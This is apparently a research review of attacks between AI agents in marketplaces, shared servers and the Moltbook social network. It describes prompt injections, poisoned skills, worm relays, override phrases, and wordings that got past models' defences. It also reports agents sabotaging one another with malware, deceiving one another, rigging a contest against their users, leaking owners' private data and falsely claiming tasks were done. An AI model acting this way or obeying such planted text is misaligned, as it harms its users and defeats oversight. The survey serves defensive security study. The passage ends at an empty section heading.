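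A model that has learned to distrust instructions in web pages and messages can still act on a false claim, because the claim contains no instruction to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. False claims are also an old problem in human commerce, and a person might believe the same listing.

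Louck and colleagues also tested the false claims on Google's consumer assistant, a product in real use. The assistant rejected the most effective sentence in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the same sentence on a web page it had fetched. A weaker wording worked in 7 of 12 trials, and a page without any false claim never changed the recommendation. The premium version of the assistant followed the strongest claim in 11 of 13 trials. The researchers acted as the customer and used a web page in place of the merchant, so this was not a case of a seller's agent attacking a stranger's agent. The trials do show that a finished product has this weakness even with its filters on.

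The same team built a defence that compares the cart with the products the merchant displayed and ties each payment lookup to the current user. It blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases. It stopped none of the 68 carts that resulted from false claims, because each contained a real product at its listed price. For these, the researchers added a rule that asks the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products and the user has set no budget. The rule caught all 68, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product, because those 16 had no stated budget.

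### Sellers that exaggerate without being told to

In the tests above, researchers wrote the sellers' lies. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined what sellers' agents would write if told only to win more customers. The team gave a seller agent to each of twenty real tools, ten that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect data from Instagram. Before the market opened, the team ran every tool on every product or account to find out which tools could answer each of 360 questions per platform.

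A seller agent saw a sample of its tool's real output, its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and its instructions did not mention honesty or exaggeration. It could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds. The buyers were two widely available coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to choose a tool from the descriptions alone.

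Sellers running on all five models tested began to claim more than their tools could deliver. The exaggeration was mild with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose final descriptions contained on average at most 0.8 claims that the seller's own sample output contradicted. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average on Amazon was 4.7, up from 0.5 in the human vendors' original descriptions. The Gemini sellers also copied the most popular descriptions, until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly took the first one listed. Buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on the Amazon questions, where random choice would have achieved 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

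Claude Opus 5 had almost completely resisted the false claims in the AP2 tests, but as a buyer on Amazon it did little better than chance. In the AP2 tests it could question a suspicious claim or suggest another product. On Amazon, nearly every seller made the same claims, and the buyer had to pick one with no way to check them.

Independent information makes lies easier to detect. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose routes based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could spot the liar by comparing them. As the lying became more frequent, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while its Sonnet models fell to 62%. Tang and colleagues recommend that marketplaces publish records of what each tool actually returns,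 which could provide similar evidence.

Whether this kind of exaggeration counts as an attack is debatable. The sellers' agents misled buyers' agents against their users' interests without being told to, but this resembles false advertising more than a takeover. It was also easy to reduce. Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated only mildly when sellers were asked, in one added sentence, to claim only what their tools returned. Adding a sentence telling sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected made the exaggeration worse.

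A direct order to cheat has a larger effect. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents bought, sold, haggled and rated one another. After 30 simulated days, the researchers put one of five models in charge of 20 agents and ran the market for another week. With ordinary instructions, all five models sometimes tried to promise the same item to several buyers. This could be carelessness rather than fraud, since the platform did not reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer. In about 15% of the deals these sellers agreed to, the sale went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, that share rose to 33%, and to 55% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from selling items the sellers never had.

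### Three agents on one server

Agents can also come into conflict while doing ordinary office work. In one experiment in its August 2026 post, Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. It told all three to rewrite a program on a fourth, shared machine, but each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models.

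All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed the other agents' programs, and they disabled their user accounts. Some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. No outside attacker was involved, and nothing in the task called for sabotage. Anthropic describes the agents' code as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

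The agents' notes show that some of the deception was deliberate. A Claude Opus 4.6 agent that was supposed to use Rust planned to make its program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave its kill script a harmless-looking name to make it harder for the others to find. A Mythos Preview agent considered removing the other agents' administrator rights, noted that this could harm "real colleagues", and weighed that against an endless fight that would make the server unusable.

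Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth group was runs that never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

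The 98% describes only how the Mythos 5 runs ended, not whether they were peaceful throughout. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realised that they had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in messages attached to their code, removed their malicious programs and asked a human to step in.

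A truce could also go against what the users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three languages. In one run, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions.

Most of this sabotage does not meet the definition of an agent-to-agent attack, which works through content that the target reads. Disabling an agent's account, for example, does not mislead the agent. The malware is also not a prompt worm, since it acts on programs and accounts. But the result shows that incompatible tasks alone can make agents hostile. The worm experiments could not show this because the researchers supplied the malicious text or the drive to spread it.

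Agents can also disable a shared system without hostility. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they checked for a free slot up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### From simulations to real markets

In Magentic Marketplace, the researchers decided that some sellers would cheat and wrote the text for them, so the results show how well a buyer's agent copes with an attack, but not how many real sellers would try one. Some models obeyed planted instructions, and they would probably do the same in real shops unless the surrounding product filtered the text. The test on Google's consumer assistant suggests that such filters can miss content from the web.

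Anthropic's experiment shows that sabotage can arise without an attacker and how often such conflicts end badly, but not how often deployed agents get into them, because the researchers created the conflict. They gave the agents three incompatible orders, enough access to lock one another out and four hours without supervision. Withholding administrator rights would have limited the damage, since the agents could not then have disabled one another's accounts. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the test, but the post gives no details of that behaviour, so this statement is only weak evidence that agents have sabotaged one another outside the laboratory.

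None of these studies reports a seller's agent attacking a buyer's agent in a real marketplace. Attackers have stolen money through crypto payment bots and published fraudulent skills, but those attacks did not involve a seller's agent deceiving a buyer's agent in a sale negotiation.

There may have been few real deployments where one agent could attack another. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 ways to attack the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and rated eight as high-risk. They demonstrated those eight on their own system because no complete public AP2 deployment was available. AP2 did not support purchases without the user present until April 2026.

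The closest thing to a real market of this kind was Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that Anthropic ran four versions of the market and that the employees exchanged the goods in one of them. The agents closed deals for a snowboard, a folding bicycle and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, with no human approval during the run. But the participants all worked for the same company, and Wang et al.'s comparison table lists no runs in which Anthropic put the agents under pressure or told them to cheat. The experiment shows that agents can complete real sales for their owners, but it did not test what happens when a seller is a fraud.

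## Tests run by researchers on live platforms

Security researchers have also tested attacks with harmless payloads on agents that strangers had set up for their own use. One test used a campaign of posts on Moltbook, and another used a skill on ClawHub. Two other tests targeted agents that ran around the clock, but on platforms that the researchers or their employer controlled.

### Posts that sent agents to a link

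Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes the Moltbook campaign. Researchers at Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, wanted to know how many agents were really active on the site and whether a stranger's posts could get them to act.

The attack relied on the way agents read Moltbook. The skill that connects an OpenClaw agent to the site includes instructions to set up a *heartbeat*, a task that runs every 30 minutes by default. At each run, the agent downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook and follows them, fetching the 15 newest posts in the communities it subscribes to, the 15 newest on the whole site, and the top ten in the "Hot" ranking. A stranger's text can therefore reach the model when the owner isn't using the agent.

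Getting a post in front of many agents was harder than the researchers expected. Some posts had stayed near the top of the "Hot" ranking for over 17 days, and a new one would have needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to join them. That left the lists of newest posts, where cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds. The researchers' estimates of how long a post stayed visible there range from less than a minute to ten minutes. If agents check once every 30 minutes at random moments, a post visible for one minute reaches about 3% of them, and one visible for ten minutes reaches about 33%.

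The researchers wrote their first post by hand, in the style of a prompt injection. It drew five upvotes, several comments and the first visits to the link. When they reposted it, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours because of the duplicate content. A modified version got no upvotes or comments.

To test wordings without these limits, the team copied a list of new posts from Moltbook to its own server, replaced one with a test post and pointed its own agents at the copy. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, which seemed popular with OpenClaw users. They largely ignored simple injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam or pushed for engagement. Non-English posts also did worse. Stories such as "I audited the Agent Mesh. Here is what I found" did well, especially if they ended with an open question. Posts about heartbeats, skills and agent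 configuration also did well, and Zenity Labs suggests that this is because the same terms already appear in the agents' own instructions.

The researchers did not investigate why plain injections failed. The models probably recognised them, since most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested also rarely obeyed a plain fake command in a web page. A story about an audit makes the link look worth opening without including a command. Similarly, a merchant's false claim in the payment tests made the more expensive product look like the sensible choice.

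The team ran the campaign from many Moltbook accounts, which it controlled through OpenClaw. A new account could post once every two hours on its first day and once every 30 minutes after that. Automated jobs wrote a different post each time, varying the persona, tone and structure to get past the duplicate check, and upvoted it from the team's other accounts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the team, and 19 comments from other accounts. Apart from its harmless payload, the campaign fits the definition of an agent-to-agent attack because agents delivered the posts, though people planned and directed all of it.

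In less than a week, more than 1,000 unique internet addresses requested the linked page over 1,600 times. They came from more than 70 countries, including 468 in the United States, 72 in Germany and 33 in the United Kingdom. A Zenity product page gives lower figures for the same campaign, over 900 addresses and 1,400 requests, probably from an earlier count.

### What a visit to a link proves

The number of internet addresses may differ from the number of agents, because several agents on one office network can share an address and a single laptop can use several in a week. Some visitors may also have been people, who can read Moltbook too, or programs that index the web. Zenity Labs counted only requests that came through the links in its posts, but does not explain how it told agents from other readers. In its conclusion, Zenity Labs refers to "hundreds" of agents rather than a thousand.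 Still, agents probably made most of the visits, because few people would read a list that fills with spam every few seconds.

The campaign doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read a post and left the link alone.

A visit shows that an agent acted on a stranger's post without its owner asking it to. But opening links is ordinary behaviour for an agent on a social network, and many owners would not object. As the researchers note, an attacker could have embedded far more harmful instructions in the posts, but they did not measure how many agents would have followed them.

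The visits are more worrying as a first step in an attack, because attackers can write anything on their own page and change it at any time. On Moltbook, they have to compete with spam and avoid the duplicate check. In Ye and colleagues' test, nearly all of the models obeyed a plain fake command at most 2% of the time. If 2% of 1,000 visiting agents obeyed a command hidden on the attacker's page, the attacker would take over 20 agents. Better wording could raise that number, and tighter permissions could reduce the damage each agent could do.

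The researchers also saw other agents publish variations of their posts, and they link to three examples. This suggests that the content spread from the researchers' posts to those of other agents. They do not report how many agents did this, whether the copies kept the link in the original post, or whether any further agent acted on a copy. An agent may also imitate a popular post without treating anything in it as an instruction, so the copies are not good evidence of a worm.

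The conditions were as close to ordinary use as Moltbook allows. Owners had connected their agents to the site, chosen what access to give them, and left them running. It is less clear how much an attacker could have gained, since an agent set up only to post on Moltbook has little worth stealing.

### The skill "What Would Elon Do?"

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on ClawHub, then named ClawdHub. It promised to help users think and decide like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, which includes an interview with O'Reilly, describes the skill as an experiment. Anyone who used it saw a message saying they had been harmlessly hacked.

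*Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, a case record in ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's database of attacks on AI systems, lists the steps O'Reilly took. He put the malicious prompt in a second file, which users were unlikely to see because ClawHub did not display all of a skill's files. He also registered a domain whose name resembled the repository's. When a user asked the coding agent Claude Code what Elon would do, the agent read both files and asked for permission to run a command that contacted this domain. The user approved it because the name looked legitimate. The command then contacted O'Reilly's server, and the user saw a warning about installing skills without reading them.

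O'Reilly also inflated the skill's download count to make it look popular. He told The Stack that ClawHub did not limit downloads or check for repeat downloads by the same person, so he requested the file in a loop until the counter passed 4,000. This took the skill to the top of the download charts, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he cancelled the experiment. MITRE (2026) mentions "4,000+ downloads within a single hour", which readers could easily mistake for 4,000 victims.

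Chang, Narajala and Habler, writing for the network equipment company Cisco, ran the skill on OpenClaw and called it "functionally malware". Their scanner found nine problems, two of them critical: a command that silently sent data to a server controlled by the skill's author, and an injected instruction for the agent to run this command without asking. They also noticed that somebody had inflated the skill's ranking, and warned that malicious people could do this. They do not mention O'Reilly or the experiment.

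The skill was a demonstration by a researcher, O'Reilly, who described it that way in interviews at the time. MITRE recorded it as a proof of concept that did no harm. Cisco's description of the mechanism can still be right, because a scanner can detect a hidden command that contacts an outside server but not why the author put it there. O'Reilly later replaced the skill with a disarmed version. Playbooks' *wed skill*, a copy in another directory, includes a note that the original only sent an anonymous ping to count how often it ran. MITRE and Cisco also differ on whether the agent asked before running the command, which may be because MITRE's record concerns Claude Code and Cisco used OpenClaw, or because they had different versions of the skill.

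Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, probably confused O'Reilly's demonstration with real malware. Citing monitoring by the security company GoPlus, it called the skill a Trojan that stole browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallet keys and SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), gave attackers remote control of the infected machine and caused real financial losses. A criminal could have published a malicious skill under the same name, but the story also describes the faked download numbers and top ranking of O'Reilly's experiment.

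ClawHub also hosts a copy of the demonstration, uploaded from another account. The copy reads the computer's name and contacts a counter before it reveals the lesson. According to ClawHub's security report, *Wed 1.0.1*, all 64 antivirus products rated the copy clean, but ClawHub's own scanner, which also examines the written instructions, flagged it as high-risk. The copy's listing shows only two installations, alongside a figure of 14,900 that appears to be the number of downloads.

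| Account | Description of the skill | Harm described |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media, from O'Reilly | Security experiment | None |
| MITRE | Proof of concept | None |
| Chang and colleagues | "Functionally malware" | Data sent to the author's server |
| ClawHub, on the copy | Deceptive security prank | Commands run without clear consent |
| Coinlive | Trojan | Stolen keys and lost money |

Anyone who compiles incidents from such reports could count this one experiment as a demonstration, a malware infection and a theft, and then count the copy as another malicious skill. MITRE describes its February 2026 review of OpenClaw as an analysis of "critical incidents", but security researchers produced all four cases. In one of the other cases, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and took over an agent by typing into its chat. In another, the security company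 HiddenLayer showed that a malicious web page could plant lasting instructions in an agent. These cases reveal real weaknesses, but not that criminals had used them.

In O'Reilly's test, developers found the skill in a public repository and ran it on their own machines under ordinary conditions. The test reached the second level of success because agents acted on the hidden prompt but nobody was harmed. It was not an agent-to-agent attack, because no agent is reported to have written, published or recommended the skill.

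### Microsoft's internal network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent represented a human and became active every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, send private messages, schedule meetings, pay one another and trade goods. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5, and had weeks of conversation history by the time of the tests. For protection, the platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts and blocked those with a poor reputation from using certain tools.

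The first attack was a worm disguised as a relay game. The attacker sent one agent a message telling it to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. After six hops, the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes until the agents reached their action limits. The worm used over 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the agents' owners.

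This is clear evidence that the message spread over several hops, but not of a growing outbreak. The message instructed each agent to choose one recipient, so each copy could lead to at most one more. Instructions to choose two recipients might have made the message multiply, but Microsoft reports no such test.

In the second attack, the attacker got a reputable agent to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The post received 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Other agents invented supporting evidence. One agent that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" got more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing on the forum pointed to the attacker, who had never posted there.

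The third attack targeted agents that check a claim before acting on it. The attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names, and each wrote to the target about the same invented audit, citing the other two as independent confirmation. One target got all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with a list of five agents it had been talking to privately and summaries of those conversations. Another target added text from the attacker to its own system prompt. Some agents refused, including one that replied, "a chorus is not a credential". The researchers write that "many" agents complied, but they do not give a rate.

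In the last attack, the attacker used an innocent agent as a go-between, telling it to act as the target's "onboarding buddy", ask about the target's set-up and report back. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the target revealed its owner's medical schedule, disability accommodation, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the go-between passed them on. A filter that looks for copies of the attacker's text would have missed this, because the target never saw that text.

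Some agents also became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post on the forum, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. *Mind Viruses* found that ideas could spread between agents in a coding team, and a useful idea seems to have spread here too. Microsoft Research does not report how much the attacks' success rate fell.

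The test was closer to ordinary use than most laboratory studies, because the agents had real histories and human owners, and some agents passed the attackers' fake security alerts on to them. But Microsoft ran the platform and kept it sandboxed, and the researchers chose the six agents for the worm. They also do not break the results down by model, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were already old in April 2026, so it is hard to tell how well the attacks would work on newer agents.

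### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, built and tested a smaller network of six OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own storage and usually had an email account. Four used the open model Kimi K2.5 and shared one server on the chat service Discord. The other two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server. The agents could run any command and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them as ordinary users or as attackers.

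The study presents eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In one case, an agent that had to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

Most of these failures involved a person talking to an agent, but some occurred between agents. The researchers saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and agents shared defamatory claims about people or other agents. Other attacks failed, including a prompt injection broadcast to several agents and a request for help forging an email.

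Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses nobody had thought of. Because a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, they did not repeat each attack many times. The eleven cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often such failures would happen.

The software and long conversations were realistic, but the study took place in a private laboratory. The researchers owned the agents and gave them unusually broad permissions, and everyone who attacked them was taking part in the study. The agents also did little on their own. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently. This continued after an OpenClaw update on 10 February fixed some of the faults. A prompt worm needs agents that read and send messages without a person prompting them, so it would have had difficulty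 spreading through this network. On Moltbook, agents belonging to many strangers were at least reading posts and opening links by themselves.

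## What was observed on Moltbook, a social network for agents

Others besides Zenity's researchers have tried to make agents on Moltbook act on a post, with less harmless aims. Because posts on the site are public, several teams have collected and counted these attempts. Their figures range from about one post in 280 to one item in ten, largely because they counted different things. None of the teams could see the logs of the agents that read the posts.

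### How many attacks there were

Riegler and Gautam (2026), of the Norwegian research institute Simula, published *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* three days after the site opened. They had written a program that copied posts from Moltbook without taking part. By 31 January it had copied 19,802 of the site's roughly 44,000 posts. They found instructions aimed at AI agents in 506 of the copied posts (2.6%).

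An account called thehackerman posted 60 times, nearly always with the same text. In a hidden block, it asked "AI agents reading this" to upvote the post and follow another account, Hackerclaw. An agent that obeyed would have cast a vote that its owner might never have noticed. Riegler and Gautam also single out an account called AdolfHitler, which told agents that their hesitation was only "trained compliance" and gave them a command for following the account. They attribute 61% of comments with such commands to this account, but that is only 17 of 28.

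Later studies used other definitions. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched nine days of the Simula archive for seven kinds of attack, from hidden instructions to anti-human rhetoric. In 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a language model sorted posts into benign, toxic, manipulative and malicious, and a security specialist then checked those it had labelled malicious. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) searched for keywords in categories that included marketing. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 text patterns to 78 days of posts.

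| Study | Dates of posts | What it counted | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 28–31 January | Instructions to agents reading the post | 506 of 19,802 posts | 2.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | Seven kinds of attack | 15,915 in 483,065 posts and comments | 3.3% |
| 10a Labs | 28 January–13 February | Scams, theft of credentials, harmful commands | 3,378 of 228,684 posts | 1.5% |
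| Keane, full sample | Collected from February on | Seven keyword categories | 13,799 of 137,014 posts and comments | 10.1% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January–14 April | 11 text patterns | 9,247 of 2,615,098 posts | 0.35% |

### Why the rates differ

These studies use the term "prompt injection" differently. Zhang and colleagues put only 3.7% of the attacks they counted, or about 590, in that category. They classed 31.9% as social engineering and 61.5% as "API injections", which contain ready-made commands for the interface that programs use to operate the site. Riegler and Gautam counted the hidden block that thehackerman posted as prompt injection, although it also contained such commands. Zhang and colleagues' prompt injections and API injections together make up about 2.1% of all posts and comments, close to the early figure of 2.6%.

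Pattern matching also catches innocent posts. One of Gautam and colleagues' patterns is the start of a common command for contacting a website, which any tutorial might include. Zhang and colleagues' example of a prompt injection is a post about a flaw in Moltbook's voting system, with working code to exploit it, but they acknowledge that the post was also a bug report. Pattern matching misses attacks that contain no command, such as the made-up audit story that Zenity used to get agents to open a link.

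Broader definitions produce much higher numbers. 10a Labs classed 18.28% of posts as harmful, but most of these were "manipulative", a category that includes flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric. 10a Labs says this category may be too broad. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examines any language that urges an action, which Gautam and colleagues say it found in 18.4% of posts. Many of these posts must be harmless, since even advice to try a tool counts.

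Sampling matters just as much when a few accounts post in bulk. 10a Labs found that Hackerclaw and thehackerman, probably run by the same person, published 7,179 posts on 31 January, 4,999 of them in one minute. Most repeated a slogan about karma (the site's measure of reputation), but 1,884 contained requests for agents to upvote and follow, disguised as system instructions. The Simula program normally fetched 50 posts every two minutes, so it would have missed nearly all of a burst like this. If Riegler and Gautam had captured all 1,884, their count would have been more than four times as high.

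The number of posts per day also rose, from about 6,600 in the early Simula sample to about 33,500 over the 78 days. Injections fell by less than a third, from about 170 a day to about 120, but their share of posts fell to about a seventh of its earlier level, mainly because other posts multiplied. Nearly two thirds of posts in the longer archive concern cryptocurrency, and 14.3% are exact repeats by title and author. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have used identical patterns and the collection program had gaps. On 9 February, when posting peaked, it probably captured fewer than a tenth of the day's posts.

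Some of Keane's figures appear inconsistent. The paper reports that the injection rate fell from 18.85% in a first sample of 47,735 items to 10.07% in the full sample. It attributes the fall to a single account, moltshellbroker, which supplied 27% of the injections in the first sample and 3.1% in the full one. But the first sample contained 4,209 injections, which is 8.8% of 47,735, so by these counts the rate rose slightly. Keane also describes the full sample as an expansion of the first, but 3.1% of the full sample's injections is about 430, fewer than the 1,137 that moltshellbroker supplied in the first sample.

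The warning about dominant accounts still holds, since removing moltshellbroker lowers the rate in the first sample from 8.8% to 6.6%. But the definition of an injection probably affects the rate more. About 65% of the injections in that sample were in a category based on phrases such as "you are now" and "pretend you are", which also appear in ordinary role-play. Another 17% were marketing.

### What the attackers wanted

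Many malicious posts were attempts to get more than a vote from other agents. In one that 10a Labs found, the author offered every agent free access to Claude Opus 4.5 through an unfamiliar server. An agent that accepted would have sent its prompts through that server, where the operator could read them and alter the replies. Another author invited agents to join a "hospital gateway" by running a command that downloaded and executed a script. A third complained about a human who kept sharing API keys (the passwords that programs use), then asked other agents for their keys.

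Permiso's *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem* describes an attack on Rufio, an OpenClaw agent that the security company set up to look for threats to agents and their owners. When Rufio posted warnings on Moltbook, an account called samaltman (unrelated to OpenAI's chief executive) replied with instructions intended to make Rufio delete its own account. The same account also tried to get agents to change their SOUL.md files. Other accounts promoted schemes to drive up the price of a cryptocurrency, or spread a text called "Liberation Protocol" that urged agents to ignore their restrictions.

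Unlike researchers working from an archive, Permiso could observe what happened to its own agent, Rufio. Rufio recognised the attacks and kept reporting new ones every few hours. Permiso describes no case of an injection on Moltbook succeeding against Rufio or anyone else's agent. But Rufio had been told to hunt for threats, which probably made it harder to fool than an agent told to socialise.

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* gives the most detailed account of an attempted theft. The attacker began with an emotional post, apparently from an agent publishing its owner's Ethereum key in revenge for mistreatment. The post was meant to draw agents to the account's other threads. Those contained a block marked as critical instructions, followed by a long text telling the reader to create a skill that would transfer cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation.

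For the theft to work, an agent would have to read the second post, treat the block as instructions, create the skill and have access to a wallet with money in it. Some agents commented that the post was an attack and warned others not to process it. Zenity Labs suspects that agents with wallets were at risk but says the success of the attempts "has not yet been verified".

Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so a theft should be easier to confirm than most other actions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports 12,470 Ethereum addresses collected from Moltbook, of which 3,529 had a confirmed transaction history. This history shows that somebody had used the addresses, but not that an injection caused any of the payments.

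### What replies and votes can show

Replies are the closest thing in the archives to evidence of what agents did. Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, meaning that agents warned others or reported the post. In another 17.0%, agents discussed the post as philosophy. About 70% were neutral.

The 4.9% is not a success rate, because it leaves out agents that read a post and did not reply, whether or not they obeyed it. It is also based on what agents wrote, not on what they did. The attacker may have written some of the replies from other accounts.

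One post on the site avoided part of this problem by making the reply itself the requested action. Its hidden text asked any agent that processed it to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and its username, so each correct reply from an independent agent would have been good evidence that the hidden instruction worked. Zhang and colleagues describe the post as a test for agents that obey embedded instructions, but they do not say how many agents replied with the word.

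Votes are less reliable evidence than replies. Zhang and colleagues found that attack posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts, and concluded that the platform rewarded attacks. But the site's four highest-scoring posts, which they class as social engineering, account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. The top one, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, but the dataset contains only 27,269 agents, and no more than about 10,000 were active within any 24 hours. The published code for exploiting the voting flaw sent 50 vote requests at once, so manipulation is a more likely explanation than popularity. The difference in comments was smaller, with an average of 8.0 on attack posts and 3.8 on other posts.

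Warnings from other agents may have offered some protection. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* reports that posts with risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw replies that objected or urged caution. The study had no records of what agents did with their tools, so it could not show whether these replies stopped any agent from following the instructions. An agent may also read a post and act on it before the first warning appears.

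### The search for a message that spread

A prompt worm should be easier to find in an archive than a theft, because it has to leave copies of itself where other agents will read them. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who bred spreading texts in the laboratory, also searched real Moltbook posts for signs that one had spread there. They used a public collection of 1.4 million posts up to 18 March and narrowed it down in stages:

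1. They removed posts that mentioned mbc-20, a token that spammers had promoted heavily. This left 0.7 million.
2. They searched for phrases that might indicate an attempt to spread, such as "repost this", "modify your soul" and "ignore previous instructions". About 35,000 posts matched.
3. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each of these was trying to spread something like a mind virus. About 2,000 posts by some 400 authors remained.
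4. They looked across the archive for related posts, which might share a link, an unusual name, a run of ten words or a similar overall meaning.

The last step produced clusters in which one account or a small group had written most of the posts. These clusters at first looked like successful outbreaks, but the posts soon stopped once those accounts stopped posting.

The clearest example is an invitation for agents to post in a community called m/askmoltys about daily life with their human. It included instructions to add the full invitation to that post and all their future posts, and to save this rule in their memory. It ended with detailed steps for posting, following and voting through the site's interface. The invitation therefore had the main parts of a prompt worm, including the storage step that laboratory worms depend on, but its payload was only an advert.

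Seven accounts posted the invitation at the same steady rate and produced the great majority of the copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues think one person probably ran all seven. Other agents reposted the invitation, apparently because they had followed its instructions, but these reposts ended soon after the seven accounts stopped. If the reposting agents had recruited others, copies should have kept appearing, so the team concludes that the invitation spread at most one hop from the seven accounts. The reproduction number among the agents that picked it up was therefore close to zero, however many agents the seven accounts had reached directly.

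The team found one partial exception, Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that attracted wide attention in the site's first days. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, including a call to carry the "Clawspel" to Discord servers, Slack workspaces and other agent communities. Here, others kept posting about it for a while after that agent slowed down.

Agents may have written those later posts because their owners told them to join, rather than because other agents persuaded them. The religion was also popular with people on the internet, so owners may have read about it there. The posts included a command to install a skill that overwrote the agent's SOUL.md and memory with the religion's texts. Agents other than the main author wrote fewer than ten posts containing this command, so the installed files apparently did little to make agents pass the command on.

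An installer of this kind could still be dangerous. The team's ordinary spreading texts had failed on its local copy of Moltbook, partly because unrelated posts drowned them out. The team had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash, but only when it combined a text with a script that replaced SOUL.md. An agent then had to be persuaded to run only one command, and the script installed an exact copy of the worm.

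The search could have missed some kinds of spread. It relied on explicit phrases, so it would not have found a text that persuaded agents to copy it without asking them to. It removed every post that mentioned mbc-20, so it would also have excluded a worm that advertised that token. It could not find a message that agents passed on only in private or on other platforms.

An attacker spreading a worm on Moltbook also usually had only one message to persuade a target, with little chance to answer its doubts. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments on Moltbook replied directly to a post and only 0.09% were two or more levels deeper. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. By contrast, the attacker in *AgentWorm* had up to eight turns of conversation with the target, and each agent in the *Mind Viruses* chain experiment had ten.

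### How far the attacks got

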